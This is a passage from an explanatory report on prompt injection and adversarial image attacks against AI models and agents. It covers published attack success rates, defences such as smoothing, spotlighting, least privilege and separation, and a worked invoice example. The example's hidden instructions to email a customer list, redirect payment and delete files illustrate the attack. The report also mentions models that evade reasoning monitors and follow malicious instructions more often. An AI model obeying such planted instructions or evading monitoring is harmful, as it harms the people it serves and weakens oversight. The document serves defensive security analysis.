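where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. If α is 80% and there are ten copies, the defence works 99.4% of the time. If an attacker finds a patch that survives on most copies, so that α is only 40%, voting makes things slightly worse and the defence works 37% of the time.

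Sun and colleagues tested SmoothVLM on 300 pictures that had all successfully attacked LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4. It cut the success rate to 5% or less. Depending on the settings, 67% to 95% of the answers recovered the meaning of the answer to the original picture. In the worst case, about a third of users would still have received a poor answer, even though nearly all the attacks failed.

The researchers also tried to design patches that would survive the blackouts, but these almost always failed. They argue that a better search would take at least five hours, compared with half an hour for an ordinary patch. This is weak protection against someone willing to leave a computer running overnight. They acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to small changes spread over the whole picture.

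In the published test, a second language model sorted the answers for the vote by checking whether each one matched the attacker's target text. A real service wouldn't know that text, so it would need another way to sort the answers. It would also have to run the model about ten times per picture. Sun and colleagues report that this took less than a minute, which is acceptable for one photograph but could add most of an hour to an agent's task with 50 screenshots.

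Cleaning did almost nothing against the patches that Wang and colleagues (2026) designed to mislead robots.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

The easiest defence against written instructions is to tell the model which material to distrust. Spotlighting puts special markers around part of the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. The attacks supplied with AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1%, but the rates rose above 95% when an automated search adapted the attacks to each defence. Human attackers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

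These attacks were in text, but a marker around an image works on the same principle, since it only adds tokens to the model's input. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction in a picture, just as on a web page.

Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks by rewarding it when it continues the user's task despite a planted instruction. However, it may learn to resist only the attacks it meets in training. OpenAI therefore trained another model to invent new ones, as described in *GPT-Red* (2026). In this method, called self-play, the attacking model learns to find instructions that work while the other model learns to resist them. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A low attack success rate on one of those tests therefore no longer distinguishes a strong defence from an average one.

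### Rates that developers have published

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. In a test of browser agents, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment to adapt its instructions, and reported the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No extra safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
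| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards around the model helped more than the choice of model did. Even so, a success rate of 1.4% could be a serious problem for an agent that reads hundreds of web pages a day, if many of them contained attacks as strong as these.

Repeated attempts also make an attack much more likely to succeed. The security firm Gray Swan ran a separate test of Opus 4.5, which The Decoder describes in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The actual figures were lower, apparently because the model resisted some kinds of attack almost every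 time and failed against others after fairly few attempts.

Agents that operate a whole computer did worse. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

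Later models did much better on the developer's own tests. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose the 129 browser scenarios, so they were not a random sample of real attacks. Even if they had been, no successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%, by the rule used earlier for web pages.

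Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports. But the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and Anthropic notes that in some situations it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Resisting strangers' instructions and refusing a user's harmful requests are separate abilities, so a model can get better at one and worse at the other.

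None of these figures separ​ates images from text. VentureBeat writes that the Opus 4.6 card breaks down its results by where the agent works, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers vision under model safety and prompt injection under robustness, and its table of contents has no heading for injection through images. The results for agents with a graphical interface are the nearest substitute, because these agents usually work from screenshots. Their much higher rate on Opus 4.6 is consistent with the screen being a weak point, but the tasks also differed from those in the coding test. A developer could settle the question by testing the same instructions as text and as an image.

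### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

Standards bodies and security agencies do not expect a complete solution. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave its view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. Language models lack that separation, so David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

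David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage they cause. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

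OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among the risks for applications built on language models. In its 2025 list, OWASP wrote that it is unclear whether any foolproof way to prevent it exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in its 2025 report on attacks against machine learning that current defences do not fully protect against every technique. It suggested that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

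Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent with this advice. A very low success rate for known kinds of attack is valuable, but it doesn't prove that no working attack exists, especially since earlier defences failed as soon as attackers adapted to them.

### An assistant that reads an invoice

Suppose a company's AI assistant receives suppliers' invoices as images, records them and arranges payment. One invoice contains a faint line of text with three instructions: email the customer list to an outside address, pay the money into a new bank account, and delete the company's copy of the invoice.

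Under least privilege, an assistant gets only the access its job requires. The invoice assistant needs the invoices and the payment program but not email or the customer list, and without access to the list, it can't leak it. David C recommends that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, the assistant couldn't read the customer list while processing a supplier's bill, because the supplier isn't allowed to read it.

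Least privilege alone doesn't protect the money, because arranging payments is still part of the assistant's job. The company can also require a clerk to confirm each payment to a new account. The confirmation screen has to take the name and account number directly from the payment order, because a summary written by the assistant might describe the change as a routine update. Requests also have to be rare enough for clerks to read them, so confirming only new accounts or unusually large sums would work better than confirming every invoice.

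Separation keeps the order to delete the file from reaching the component that could act on it. One model reads the picture but has no tools, and it can return only an invoice number, a date and an amount in a fixed format. Another component, which never receives the picture, decides what to do based on the clerk's original request. The words "delete the file" don't fit into any of the three fields, so they aren't passed on. David C describes 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design.

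| Design | Harm it prevents | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The customer list leaves the company | Misuse of the access the assistant does need |
| Confirmation | Money goes to a stranger's account | The clerk approves without looking |
| Separation | The invoice adds a new action, such as deleting a file | A false number in a permitted field |

Each restriction also makes the assistant less useful. It can't email a supplier about a missing order number, and a clerk can't tell it to "do what this letter asks", because separation is meant to stop it from following instructions in a letter. Users sometimes want the model to act on a picture, like the parent who circled a homework problem in OpenAI's 2023 example.

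Such restrictions work best alongside a model that resists most attacks. For its coding agent GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI combined training against prompt injection with a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) and adjustable network access, according to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so logs of failed tool calls could reveal them early. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, cutting off an attacker after one attempt instead of ten would have lowered the chance of success from 33.6% to 4.7%. This works only if the attacker has to practise on the company's own system, but someone with an account for the same commercial model can practise elsewhere.

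### A false answer needs no permission

An attacker could also alter the invoice so that the model reads an amount of 1,900 as 7,900. The field accepts the number, the money goes to the right supplier, and the clerk has no reason to object unless the program compares the amount with the original order. That comparison helps because the order comes from a source the image can't affect.

A person who asks a chatbot about a photograph often has no such source. In the Roaccutane example, the assistant needs access only to the picture, so taking away its privileges changes nothing. Asking the user to confirm consequential actions does not help either, because the assistant takes none. If the program asked whether to show the answer, the user would say yes, since only someone who already knew about the medicine could tell that the answer was wrong. Separation also fails, because the picture contains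 no instruction to isolate. All of these designs control what a model may do, but they must still allow it to answer questions.

Defences against false answers therefore have to improve the model's perception, supply independent information about the picture, or help the reader judge the answer.

### Signed pictures

C2PA is a technical standard for recording a picture's origin and edits, backed by camera makers, software companies and news organisations. A camera or editing program attaches this record to the picture, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the content, and signs both digitally. If someone changes the pixels, the fingerprint no longer matches. The mismatch would expose a seller who secretly altered a manufacturer's signed photograph of a medicine.

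The seller can easily get around this. They can remove the record, which leaves a picture without credentials, like most pictures online. They can also take a new photograph, alter it and sign it openly, because a valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't show how a model will interpret the pixels.

A social network that shrinks or compresses a picture with no intent to deceive may also break the match or discard the record. To allow for such changes, cryptographers have developed proofs of edits. The publisher attaches a mathematical proof that the new picture was made from a signed original through permitted steps, such as cropping or shrinking, and anyone can check the proof without having the original. Calculated pixel changes are not a permitted step, so a picture altered this way after the camera signed it would fail the check. A picture of a printed pattern placed in front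 of the camera would still pass, and the robot experiments show that such patterns can work.

The chatbot usually can't check any of this because it doesn't process an image's metadata, so a separate program would have to examine the record and give the result to the model or the user. Even then, a missing or broken signature could help an attacker who wants people to think a real historical event was faked. A warning that the photograph had been altered would be correct, but a hasty reader might take it as confirmation that the event didn't happen.

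Provenance is therefore most useful when it leads the user to the original image. If a newspaper's archive offered its signed copy of the photograph, a chatbot could avoid the attack by checking that copy instead of the one posted online.

### Visible reasoning and cautious answers

Users who can read a model's reasoning can sometimes tell that it has misread an image, as when Grok praised the Nike features of unbranded shoes. This works only if the reasoning names what the model mistakenly identified and the user notices the error.

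Developers also increasingly doubt how much new models' written reasoning reveals. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the Astra card reports a substantial decline in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November card as stating that the newer Astra model evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. Reasoning that doesn't reveal what a model is doing is a different problem from a model simply misreading a picture, but these findings are still a reason not to treat visible reasoning as a complete record of how a model reached its answer.

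A provider could instead limit how authoritative an answer looks. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would probably not help much, since many users already know this from experience and a model's arguments can persuade even people who distrust AI.

A more specific measure would be to have the model say what it thinks the picture shows before it gives advice. If it said "This looks like a box of prenatal vitamins" instead of just "Yes, it's safe," someone holding a box of Roaccutane could notice the error. For medicines, the program could also ask the user to type the name printed on the box and look up that name instead of relying on the picture. On a social network, a bot could avoid one-word verdicts and repeat the claim it had checked, so that readers could not mistake the reply "Elon Musk" for confirmation of a death. The attack studies did not test these proposals on readers.

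Refusing to identify people is an unreliable safeguard. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused to do so for the altered report of a drug arrest but not for the one about an actor's death.
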